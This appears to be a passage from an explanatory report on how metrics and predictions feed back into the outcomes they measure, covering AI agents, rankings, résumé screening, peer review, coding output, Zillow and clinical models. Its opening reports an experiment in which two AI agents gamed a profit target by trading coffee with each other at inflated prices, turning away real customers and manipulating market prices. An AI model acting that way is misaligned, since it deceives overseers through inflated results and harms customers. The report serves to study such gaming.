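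The researchers then switched to a profit target. In one run, each Astra agent sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000, although it had cost about $7. The accounting rules counted each sale as profit immediately, and the coffee each agent had bought stayed on its books at $12,000. One agent turned away real customers because roasting coffee for them would have used up its $12,000 kilogram first.

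To close this gap, the researchers revalued each firm's stock at market prices at the end of the run. Inflated trades became rare, but the market price was not an independent measure, because the two Astra agents began to influence it. Before the run ended, they stopped selling specialty coffee to shops, then sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

Adding one sentence to the agents' instructions, either warning of an audit or forbidding fraud, stopped the inflated trades. This is encouraging, but the researchers ran each main condition only three times, and the original instructions had told the agents that only the target mattered. With the added sentence, the agents turned to legitimate methods such as selling below cost, which can raise revenue while losing money, so a rule against fraud doesn't fix a bad target.

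An assessor can use the same approach on a copy of the institution's own system, giving the agent a target it can't honestly reach and checking whether it reports the shortfall. Listing every record the agent can edit also helps, since the agent could use any of them to make its results look better.

### How a ranking changes the schools it ranks

People were adapting to metrics long before AI agents did. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder describe how American law schools responded to the yearly rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. They call it *reactivity* when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring them.

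Some schools simply gamed the ranking by moving students with low test scores into part-time programmes, which it did not count at the time. Other responses, such as shifting scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores, changed what the schools did.

The ranking was also partly self-fulfilling. Part of each school's position came from a survey in which academics and lawyers rated other law schools. They knew little about many of these schools, so earlier rankings could shape their answers. Applicants consulted the ranking too, so a school that dropped a few places for a trivial reason could attract applicants with lower test scores the next year, and would then deserve its lower place by the ranking's own criteria.

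Machine learning researchers call people's attempts to get a better result from a model *strategic classification*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a patient who exaggerates her symptoms because the hospital offers extra care to anyone its model marks as high-risk. The paper notes that this research usually assumes people change only the information the model receives. That assumption would cover the part-time programmes, but not the scholarships or the mortgage lenders who stopped interviewing applicants.

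### When the same model writes and screens job applications

Many job applicants now use language models to write their résumés, and employers use similar models to choose between them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common and had several models write a new opening summary for each, based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the original.

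After adjusting for length, tone and other measurable features of the text, the researchers found that the major models had a bias of 67 to 82% towards their own versions. The bias is the difference between two selection rates, so 82% means that a model chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

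DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own text to that of other models, but GPT-4o showed no consistent preference, even though it had one of the strongest biases against human writing. Part of the effect may therefore be a general preference for AI-written prose. The models evaluated only the summaries, whereas an employer's system would usually evaluate the whole résumé. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

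Xu and colleagues warn that the favoured style could become entrenched as applicants adopt it. The employer would have trouble noticing this, because it never learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. And if nearly everyone uses the same model, the employer will no longer learn much about an applicant from a well-written summary.

### AI on both sides of peer review

Scientific conferences offer better data on this problem because some publish their reviews. Researchers submit papers, other researchers score them, and the organisers use the scores to decide which to accept. Authors and reviewers both use language models. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs that about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI.

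If AI-assisted reviewers favoured AI-assisted papers, the scores would gradually come to measure the use of AI. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) tested for this in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. At ICLR, reviewers who used AI scored papers without signs of AI assistance 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The researchers found that AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient towards weak papers of every kind, and that AI-assisted papers were weaker on average. The apparent favouritism disappeared once the analysis took quality into account.

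The researchers also had a language model write complete reviews, but its scores were so close together that they hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. In simulations reported in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. Human reviewers who use AI seem to correct much of its leniency, so the danger would be greater if they stopped reading the papers themselves.

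*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at another large machine-learning conference, ICML 2026. One policy banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use models to understand papers and polish their own writing, but not to judge the work. Acceptance rates were almost the same under the two policies, at 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, and the people supervising the process rated them slightly better, partly because of their length.

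The similar acceptance rates do not show that AI had no effect on decisions, because the organisers could randomly assign a policy but couldn't make reviewers follow it. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to a use it did not allow. The two groups' use of AI therefore differed less than their policies did. The similar rates also don't show whether reviewers chose the right papers under either policy.

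You, Cao and Gurevych (2026), in *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI*, use a simple mathematical model to argue that scores can look reliable even as authors lose their reason to do careful work. They write the correlation between scores and true quality as

ρ = 1/√(1 + (1 − q)²r)

Here q is the probability that reviewers check a paper instead of judging it by its appearance, and r is the variance of their errors when they judge by appearance, divided by the variance of true quality. If reviewers check one paper in five and r is 0.1, the correlation is about 0.97, which seems excellent.

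But an author knows that four papers in five will be judged on appearance. In the model, authors put all their effort into appearance once

(1 − q)γ ≥ f′(0)

where γ is the reward for polishing a paper that nobody checks, and f′(0) is the reward for the first bit of real research effort. The accuracy of the scores, which depends on r, does not come into this condition. If AI makes polishing cheaper and γ rises, authors could therefore give up on real research while the formula still gives a correlation of 0.97. You and colleagues present no data to show that this has happened, and their authors care about nothing but their scores. Still, the model is a good reason to examine people's incentives even when a metric has an excellent record.

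### What doubling the output of programmers showed

Software companies often count *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone merges them. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose merged pull requests per engineer as the measure. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

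Part of this increase may have had other causes. When the researchers compared each developer with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46. That is still a large effect, but its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

He and colleagues checked whether the developers were gaming the target. Splitting work into smaller pieces would have been the easiest way to game it, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The developers didn't just add trivial maintenance work either, since new features and bug fixes increased fastest. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose when each developer began to use AI and kept rising with use, whereas a response to the target should have appeared soon after the announcement.

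These checks make simple gaming unlikely, but they can't show that the new code was worth having. AI can easily write long code, so a bigger pull request doesn't necessarily achieve more. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes were for old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

Meanwhile, the share of the company's pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Applying these shares to the average developer's pull requests shows roughly what the target did not measure.

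| Pull requests per developer per month | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 21 | 44 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 8 | 9 |
| With no human review at all | 2 | 14 |

The number of pull requests doubled, while the number that received a written comment from a colleague hardly changed. Automated reviewers checked many of the additional pull requests. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But developers have to notice a fault before they reverse the change, and some faults take longer than a few months to cause trouble.

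In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked work through stages closer to the people who use it. They compared more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing platform GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows how much each measure increased after developers adopted every generation of AI coding tool.

| Measure | Multiple of the earlier level |
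|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Suppose a team used to make 20 pull requests and two releases a month. With these increases it would make 50 pull requests and 2.6 releases, so pull requests per release would rise from 10 to about 19. A manager would report a gain of 150% by counting pull requests, but 30% by counting releases. Neither figure measures value directly, because the new releases might contain more improvements than the old ones, or just more code.

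The usual comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases somewhat exaggerates the gap. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because these can't release software by themselves. Without those agents, commits increase by 140%, which is still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had generally risen since 2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, judged from downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. These usage figures are the closest either study comes to measuring value, and they suggest that much of the additional software has brought little benefit to users so far. The apps may be poor, or people may need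 more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The marketplace figures can't show whether the company in the first study benefited, because the marketplace study did not cover companies that sell software to other businesses, as this one does. To find out, someone would have to ask whether the company's customers can do anything useful with the software that they couldn't do before.

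## Measuring how strongly the metric drives the outcome

An assessor who has found that a prediction can affect the recorded outcome still has to measure how large the effect is. For example, if the feedback strength β is 0.9, an insurer's forecasts could be six days too short while its records show an average error of 0.6 days.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the basic mathematics in *Performative Prediction*. They start from a *distribution map*, which gives the data D(θ) that each model θ would produce. An insurer's map would assign shorter recorded stays to a strict model than to a generous one. The map is a simplification because it assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which stops being true if, say, families learn how to appeal.

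In symbols, retraining replaces the current model θₜ with the θ that minimises

Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

where Risk is the expected error, as before. The process can end at a stable point, where the model fits its own data better than any other model would but doesn't necessarily have the lowest error the institution could achieve. The *optimal point* is the model with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), where each candidate's error depends on the data that candidate would itself produce.

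Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the chance of heads. A forecast of 70% then raises the chance to 74%. Retraining on these results gives a forecast of 74%, then 74.8%, and settles at the stable point of 75%, where the forecast equals the chance of heads. The optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 at the stable point to 0.183.

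"Optimal" therefore means only that the forecaster gets the best score. Neither this definition nor the definition of "stable" includes the underlying goal. A company that compares models by their errors on real users is searching for the optimal model, whereas ordinary retraining leads towards a stable one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, an institution can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced. To confirm that the model is optimal, the institution would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

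### When retraining settles

Retraining does not always reach a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does, and that there is only one to reach, if

ε < γ / L

Here ε is the furthest the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model, and L limits how quickly the slope of the error can change as the model or the data change. (The paper writes β for L, which is unrelated to feedback strength.) Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ, so the distance shrinks if this number is below 1. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, this means the improvement that each retraining makes on existing data has to outweigh the shift that the new model then causes.

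The condition is simpler for a forecast of a single number, such as an average length of stay. If the forecaster minimises squared error, γ and L are both 2 and ε is the absolute value of β, so retraining settles when β is between −1 and 1.

Decisions based on a cut-off can break the condition. Suppose a school helps all its pupils if their forecast chance of graduating is below 50%. Suppose also that everyone who gets help graduates and nobody else does. If the forecast is 0%, the school helps everyone, and they all graduate. Retraining on that result raises the forecast to 100%, so the school stops helping and nobody graduates. The forecasts will alternate between 0% and 100% for as long as the school keeps retraining.

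Real cut-offs have less dramatic effects, but Farina and Perdomo cite research on Wisconsin public schools that found a jump in graduation rates at the score below which pupils get help. An average β can mislead here, because a one-point change in the forecast would matter only for pupils close to the cut-off, where it could affect whether they get help and whether they graduate.

### How a small visible error can hide a large one

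Hardt uses a simpler model to study loops in which the forecast has a strong effect. The average recorded outcome is

recorded outcome = αs + βf

where f is the forecast in use and s is what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. For the insurer, s could be the number of days patients need. The weight α is how much that need affects the record.

The forecast with the smallest squared error on a set of records is their average. The next forecast is therefore αs + βf, and the stable point is where this equals the current one:

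f = αs + βf, so f = αs / (1 − β)

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by β.

Suppose patients need 20 days and the model predicts 14, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. The average recorded stay is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6 days. Comparing the forecast with the records therefore shows an average error of 0.6 days, when the real error is 6 days. Retraining raises the forecast to 14.6 and then to 15.14. The forecasts converge on the correct value, 2/0.1 = 20 days, but each retraining removes only a tenth of the real error, so halving it takes about 6.6 retrainings. The visible error remains a tenth of the real one throughout. An insurer that retrained once a year would still be sending patients home about three days early after six and a half years.

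This assumes that the insurer trains each version on only the latest stays. If it also keeps all its old records, new stays make up a smaller share of the data each time, and the forecast moves less and less. Hardt does the same arithmetic for language models that developers train on a mixture of human writing and text from earlier versions. If a tenth of the new text is human and the developers discard the old data, the gap between the model and human writing halves in the same 6.6 rounds. If they keep everything, and the first batch is as large as each later one, the gap takes more than a thousand rounds to halve.

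### When the weights do not add up to 1

In the insurer's example α + β = 1, so the recorded stay is a weighted average of need and forecast. If the forecast were correct at 20 days, recorded stays would average 20 days. If β were 0.85 and α still 0.1, the same forecast would produce an average of 19 days. Something besides need and the forecast must then be shortening stays, such as families leaving early because they fear a bill.

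The loop turns this missing day into a much larger error. The stable point is 2/0.15, or about 13.3 days, which is a third too low. Patients then stay 13.3 days on average, as the model predicts, so the model is accurate on its own data and retraining doesn't change it.

The loop multiplies a shortfall at the correct forecast by 1/(1 − β), which is 6⅔ here. The same formula explains why the average forecast for the fictional insurer's three patients fell from the correct 14 days to 10. The first records were 1⅓ days short on average, and with a β of 2/3 the loop tripled that shortfall to 4 days.

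The table shows how much the outcome depends on the two weights when patients need 20 days and the first forecast is 14.

| α | β | First retrained forecast | Where the forecasts settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17 days | 20 days |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 14.6 days | 20 days |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 13.9 days | 13.3 days |
| 0.15 | 0.9 | 15.6 days | 30 days |
| 0.1 | 1 | 16 days | Nowhere: they rise by 2 days each time |

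The third row starts with the smallest visible error, 0.1 days, but retraining moves its forecast further from what patients need. In the fourth row, α + β is above 1, perhaps because facilities add some days of their own, and the forecasts settle far too high.

If β is 1, each forecast carries over in full to the record and the signal adds the same amount every time, so there is no stable point. If β is above 1, each step is bigger than the last. With α = 0.1 and β = 1.1, the forecasts would go from 14 to 17.4, 21.1 and 25.3 days. Such growth is unlikely for lengths of stay, since an insurer can stop paying but can't easily keep people in a nursing home after they recover. It is more plausible on a video platform, where a slightly higher predicted watch time may move a clip to the top of the page.

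Hardt shows that developers can stabilise a strong loop by penalising large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. If the penalty has weight δ, retraining settles as long as β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. But the penalty also lowers the final forecast, to αs/(1 + δ − β). In the example with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a penalty weight of only 0.1 would halve the final forecast from 20 days to 10. Developers often add such penalties for unrelated reasons, so an assessor should ask about them.

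### Calculating β from successive forecasts

If Hardt's model holds, an institution can calculate β from three successive forecasts without running an experiment. In the first example, the forecasts were 14, 14.6 and 15.14 days. The first retraining raised the forecast by 0.6 days and the second by 0.54, so β is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9. This works because αs adds the same amount to both retrained forecasts, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other.

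The insurer can then work out that αs = 14.6 − 0.9 × 14 = 2, and that the forecasts will settle at 20 days, without waiting for them to do so. But it can't separate α from s, because a product of 2 could mean that patients need 20 days and their need has a weight of 0.1, or that they need 10 days and it has a weight of 0.2. The forecasts would follow the same path in both cases, and in the second they would end up at twice the stay patients need. The insurer needs evidence from outside the loop to tell which case applies.

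The calculation also fails if conditions change between retrainings. Suppose the insurer's patients become sicker and need 22 days just before the second retraining. The third forecast becomes 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 14.6 = 15.34 days. The two increases are now 0.6 and 0.74, so the calculation gives a β of 1.23, which would mean that the loop amplifies changes with each retraining. If the new patients needed only 16 days, the same calculation would give a β of 0.23 and make a strong loop look weak. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates β when either the signal or the feedback changes over time, unless we know something about how they change.

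Chance variation is also a problem, because the method depends on small differences between averages. If the lengths of individual stays have a standard deviation of 8 days and the insurer trains on 1,000 stays, each average has a standard error of about a quarter of a day, nearly half of the 0.54-day change the insurer is trying to measure. To measure the change to within a few hundredths of a day, the insurer would need well over 100,000 stays per round.

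A developer's training methods can also distort the ratio. With a penalty of weight δ, the ratio is β/(1 + δ), so the assessor must multiply it by 1 + δ to recover β. If the developer mixes old records with new ones, the forecast moves only part of the way each time, and the ratio no longer equals β.

A ratio from three forecasts is a useful first estimate if the institution has a lot of data and its circumstances are steady. An assessor with more than three versions can check whether the ratio stays constant, as it would if β and the signal were constant.

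### Why the ranking can be right when the level is wrong

Hardt's main result is that retraining can find a weak signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. If a click depends 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, repeated retraining eventually settles on quality.

For very strong feedback, the proof relies on rescaling the predictions to the same overall size after each retraining. The predictions for all the items can be treated as the coordinates of an arrow, whose direction represents the proportions between them and whose length represents their overall level. Hardt proves that the arrow turns towards the signal however large β is, as long as α > 0, β ≥ 0 and the arrow doesn't start out pointing exactly the opposite way. If φ is the angle between the arrow and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most β/(α + β), which is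 0.9 in the click example.

Rescaling discards the length, so the result is about proportions and ranking. That may be enough for a video platform that only has to decide which clip to show first, but the insurer also needs the right number of days. Suppose three groups of patients need 10, 20 and 30 days, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.85 in every group. The forecasts settle at 6.7, 13.3 and 20 days. The ranking and proportions are correct, but patients in every group go home after only two thirds of the days they need. This model would still get a perfect score on an accuracy test based on ranking, like the measure of discrimination in the radiotherapy example.

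Even the ranking can be wrong if the feedback is stronger for some people than for others. Suppose one group needs 20 days and can't afford to stay after payment stops, so α is 0.1 and β is 0.85. A second group needs only 16 days but has savings and often appeals, so α is 0.4 and β is 0.55. The forecasts settle at 13.3 days for the first group and 14.2 for the second. The model ranks the group with less need higher, even though both forecasts match their records. Hardt's analysis allows for this case, and the formula for the stable point then applies to each group separately. An assessor should therefore estimate β by group where the data allow it, particularly for groups that differ in their ability to resist the system's output.

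The theorem also allows the signal to be any influence on the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt suggests the quality of a video, but the appeal of a misleading title would count too, and retraining would settle on whatever mixture of the two makes people watch. If nursing stays had always depended partly on what families could pay, retraining that recovered the stable signal would recover that dependence too.

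### What changes to Zillow's algorithm revealed

The property website Zillow publishes an estimate of market value, called the Zestimate, for about 104 million American homes. Sellers and buyers see it, and Zillow uses the prices they agree on to estimate the value of similar homes. The effect of the estimate on prices is hard to measure, because a good house will have a high Zestimate and a high price even if nobody looks at the website.

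Fu, Jin and Liu (2023), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, avoided this problem by studying three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm. The changes suddenly altered the estimates for most homes, although the homes themselves were the same. If asking prices then moved in the same direction as the estimates, the estimates probably caused the move. The other explanation is that people happened to change how they valued the same features of a home, in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm.

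The economists collected data on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks for two years. The table shows the estimated effect of a 1% higher Zestimate.

| Outcome | Change | Homes in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Listing price, all of 2019 | +0.733% | 17,364 |
| Listing price, within about a month of a change | +0.579% | 10,492 |
| Sale price for a given listing price | +0.081% | 1,059 |
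| The same, without the June change | +0.054%, not distinguishable from zero | 1,059 |

The effect on listing prices is large and fairly certain, but the effect on sale prices is much less certain. This is partly because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices, which ruled out most of the Austin data.

The 0.081% also leaves out any effect the Zestimate has on sale prices by changing what sellers ask for, because it compares homes with the same listing price. In the same analysis, homes with a 1% higher listing price sold for about 0.94% more. If this were entirely cause and effect, a 1% higher Zestimate could raise the sale price by around 0.7% through the listing price alone. But sellers also ask for more when a home has advantages that the data don't show, so the true effect is probably smaller.

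*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) also used changes in the algorithm. It estimated that a Zestimate $10,000 higher raises the expected sale price by $1,500, a β of 0.15. If prices are a weighted average of a home's value and its Zestimate, one round of retraining would remove 85% of an error if β is 0.15 and 30% if β is 0.7. Errors would fade in either case, but an assessor would want to know which β is closer to the true value.

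### Whether the errors fade

Fu and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used effects estimated from the real data to simulate 10,000 similar homes, and raised the Zestimates by an average of 20%. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 simulated weeks. Each step passed on only part of the disturbance, and Zillow diluted mistakes about individual homes by averaging over many comparable ones.

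The second test used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In some postcode areas, homes already on the market when the US government declared a national emergency in March 2020 sold for more than expected relative to their asking prices, and in others for less. If the loop preserved such shocks, the price gap between the two kinds of area should have persisted or grown. Among homes listed in May and June, sale prices were nearly 5% higher in the areas with a positive shock. By the autumn the difference was small and no longer distinguishable from zero.

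The result for Zestimates is less clear. The gap in estimates before listing was about 6% at first and still about 4% among homes listed in November and December, though the later figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. The pandemic also began as a shock to buyers, not as an error in the algorithm. The test is therefore good evidence against a runaway loop, but weaker evidence that Zillow's own mistakes disappear within a few months.

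In an earlier version of the study, from 2022, Fu and colleagues instead suggested that Zillow's safeguards and people's willingness to adjust their trust in the Zestimate probably kept the shock from spreading. The later version still mentions one such safeguard, which is that Zillow is more likely to hide an estimate far from the listing price.

### Whether reported accuracy can strengthen the loop

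So far β has been a fixed number. In Malik and Manzoor's theoretical model, β can grow, because people rely more on an estimate that seems accurate, and their reliance makes it seem even more accurate.

Suppose people give the Zestimate a weight of r and their own judgement a weight of 1 − r. Zillow can't observe what a home is truly worth, so it measures its error against the sale price. If r is 0.5, people have moved the price halfway to the Zestimate, and the measured error is half of what it would have been if nobody had seen the estimate. Malik and Manzoor assume that people then set their reliance by comparing the reported error m with the typical error e of their own valuations:

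r = e² / (e² + m²)

In one example, people's own valuations of a million-dollar home are typically off by $10,000. Before publication, Zillow measures an error of $20,000 for its algorithm, so people begin with a reliance of 0.2. This lowers the measured error to $16,000, which raises reliance to 0.28. The cycle repeats until reliance settles at 0.5 and the measured error at $10,000, although the true error is still almost $19,000.

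The outcome in this example is very sensitive to the starting error. If the measured error had started at $19,000, the same formulas would lead to complete reliance, with every home selling for exactly its Zestimate and a measured error of zero. A better algorithm can therefore produce a worse result, because people have more reason to trust it at the start. At complete reliance, β is 1 and α is 0, so sale prices contain no independent information about what homes are worth that retraining could use.

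Malik and Manzoor disagree with Fu and colleagues less than it first appears. They agree that a mistake about an individual home fades, and they don't expect price bubbles, because the estimates are too high for some homes and too low for others. They are concerned with how overall reliance changes. Fu and colleagues estimated the effect of the Zestimate from changes made within a single year, so they couldn't tell whether reliance was growing.

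Malik and Manzoor have some evidence for the individual parts of their model. The effect of the Zestimate varied with the width of the price range that Zillow displayed beside it, so people seem to respond to how certain the estimate appears. When Zillow updated the algorithm in June 2021, the ranges became slightly wider even though the measured errors got smaller, which would make sense if the old ranges had been too narrow. But they say that none of this confirms the mechanism. Their estimate of 15% reliance is also far below the complete reliance that the model allows. The model assumes that people never realise that the loop makes the estimates look better, and that the company never corrects for it.

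Zillow's published error rates are a simpler reason for caution. In March 2022 it reported a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. The first figure is lower largely because Zillow updates its estimate as soon as the seller lists the home with an asking price. A seller who bases that price on the Zestimate helps make the next Zestimate look accurate. The 6.9% figure is a better guide to the algorithm's accuracy without an asking price, although buyers of those homes may also have seen the estimate.

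An estimate can strongly influence prices and still benefit the people involved. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the Zestimate has on average benefited both buyers and sellers. Sellers who are less uncertain about what their home is worth can wait for a buyer who really wants it. Poorer neighbourhoods gained more than richer ones, despite less accurate estimates, because people there had been more uncertain to begin with.

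## Testing the metric against outcomes the system cannot influence

The strength of a feedback loop doesn't show whether it does harm. Zillow's estimates strongly affect asking prices and still seem to help buyers and sellers, while an insurer's forecasts could have an equally strong effect and send patients home too early. To tell such cases apart, an assessor needs an independent measure of the underlying goal. Accuracy after deployment doesn't qualify, because the system helped to produce the outcomes its predictions are compared with.

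### What accuracy can show after deployment

In the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a hospital following the model stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, although they benefit most from treatment. Suppose there are 100 of these patients and 100 with slow-growing tumours. When the hospital treats everyone, 40 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months. When it stops treating the first group, only 20 of them survive that long.

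The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here it rises from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model looks better even though twenty more people have died. In their own simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually large treatment effects.

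A higher AUC can also be good news. It depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treats patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Treats patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treats patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
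| Treated no one | Treats patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row covers doctors who start giving a preventive drug to high-risk patients. If the drug works, these patients do almost as well as everyone else, which makes the groups harder to tell apart by outcome and lowers the model's AUC. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a useful tool. The table assumes that there are only two kinds of patient, the hospital used to treat all of them or none, and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for reviewing models that hospitals have already deployed without a proper trial, and don't recommend it for new ones.

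Their second result, mentioned earlier, is a proof that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if using it changes no outcomes. In that case, for each kind of patient, either the treatment stays the same or changing it makes no difference, so the model is no use for making decisions.

This proof holds only if the two kinds of patient have different forecasts. In a real hospital, many kinds of patient share a forecast. If a new treatment helped half the patients with the same forecast and harmed the other half equally, the model would stay calibrated even though it had changed many patients' outcomes. It could also stay calibrated by coincidence, if general improvements in care offset the harm it did. So outside the simple setting, good calibration before and after deployment doesn't prove that a model is harmless or that it is useless.

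Comparing the model with a rival on recent records doesn't help much either. At the equilibrium that Farina and Perdomo describe, the deployed model's predictions look optimal in hindsight because they shaped the data. A rival model could score worse on those records and still do better if the institution deployed it instead.

### Why old data cannot reveal the feedback

An assessor could instead test the model on data from before anyone used it. Those data are free of its influence, but Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, proves that they can't show what will happen once people act on the forecasts. The proof needs only one line of algebra:

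Y = μ(H) + βA + ε

Here Y is the outcome, H is what the forecaster knows, and μ(H) is the expected outcome if nobody acts. A is the action the forecast leads to, β is the effect of one unit of action, and ε is noise. Before deployment, A is always zero, so βA is zero whatever the value of β.

Suppose a model forecasts that a share will rise by 1%, and such forecasts have been right on average. A fund now buys one unit of the share for each percentage point in the forecast, and each unit bought changes the share's return by β percentage points. If β is 0, the share still rises by 1% on average. If β is 0.5, it rises by 1.5%, and if β is −0.5, it rises by only 0.5%. The records from before the fund began to trade would be identical in all three cases, so no one could distinguish the cases using more old data or better statistics.

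Old data can even rank two models in the wrong order. In Schmitt's second example, a signal H predicts the outcome correctly on average. A bold model forecasts H, and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of H. When traders act on a forecast, they push the outcome the other way by g for each unit of the forecast:

outcome = H − g × forecast + noise

The number g is the market's sensitivity multiplied by how widely traders have adopted the model. The table gives each model's average squared error, leaving out the noise and assuming H has a variance of 1.

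| g | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (old data) | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The bold model is perfect on old data but loses once g exceeds 0.6. Each model is tested in the market that its own use creates, so the table compares two policies, not two forecasts of the same events.

In this example the feedback works against the forecast. To model a self-fulfilling metric, we can reverse the sign so that each unit of forecast adds, say, half a unit to the outcome. A model that forecasts 2H then produces an outcome of H + 0.5 × 2H = 2H, so its only error is the noise. On old data its error would be 1, which is worse than the cautious model's. A developer who tests several versions on real users and keeps the most accurate could therefore choose one that doubles every signal.

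Old data can still be useful, because Schmitt also proves that the gap between a model's error on past data and its error once deployed is small if the model's actions are small or have little effect. It may therefore be safe to judge even a complicated model on past data if it controls little money, but it may not be safe for a simple model that controls a lot.

### Why retraining can reveal what old data cannot

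Schmitt's proof is about data in which nobody acted at all, so it doesn't contradict Hardt, who calculates the feedback strength β from three successive forecasts. Each retraining puts a new forecast into use. If an insurer uses a forecast of 14 days and then one of 14.6, the action has varied, and its effect can appear in the records.

Randomisation also avoids the main weakness of Hardt's method, which gave a β of 1.23 instead of 0.9 when the insurer's patients became sicker between retrainings. Suppose the insurer had instead kept the 14-day forecast for a random half of its patients and used 14.6 days for the rest. If patients in both halves now needed 22 days, recorded stays would average 14.8 and 15.34 days. The extra sickness lengthens stays equally in both halves, so it doesn't affect the 0.54-day difference between them. Dividing that by the 0.6-day difference in forecasts gives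 the correct β of 0.9.

Schmitt proves a general version of this. When actions vary at random, ordinary regression can estimate β, and the bound on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The result covers short-run effects that grow in proportion to the action. In real markets, a trade's effect grows more slowly than the trade's size, so the effects of small random trades may poorly predict those of large ones.

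### Choosing a practical test

| Test | What the institution does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out group | Decides a random sample of cases without the score | Staff may still guess what the score would have been |
| Staggered rollout | Introduces the system site by site, in random order | The comparison ends when every site has the system |
| Random changes to the output | Moves some predictions up and others down | Small changes need a very large number of cases |
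| Cut-off comparison | Compares people just above and just below a threshold | The result may not apply to people far from the threshold |
| Audit measure | Checks the goal with a measure that earns nobody a reward | It may be imprecise, or measure something slightly different |

The first four tests can show what the system causes, but they can show how it affects the goal only if the institution measures the goal. If the insurer had a hold-out group but recorded only length of stay, it would learn whether its forecasts shorten stays, but not whether that is bad for patients. It would also have to measure an outcome such as how many patients in each group can walk and dress themselves three months later. The person who checks should not know which group a patient was in.

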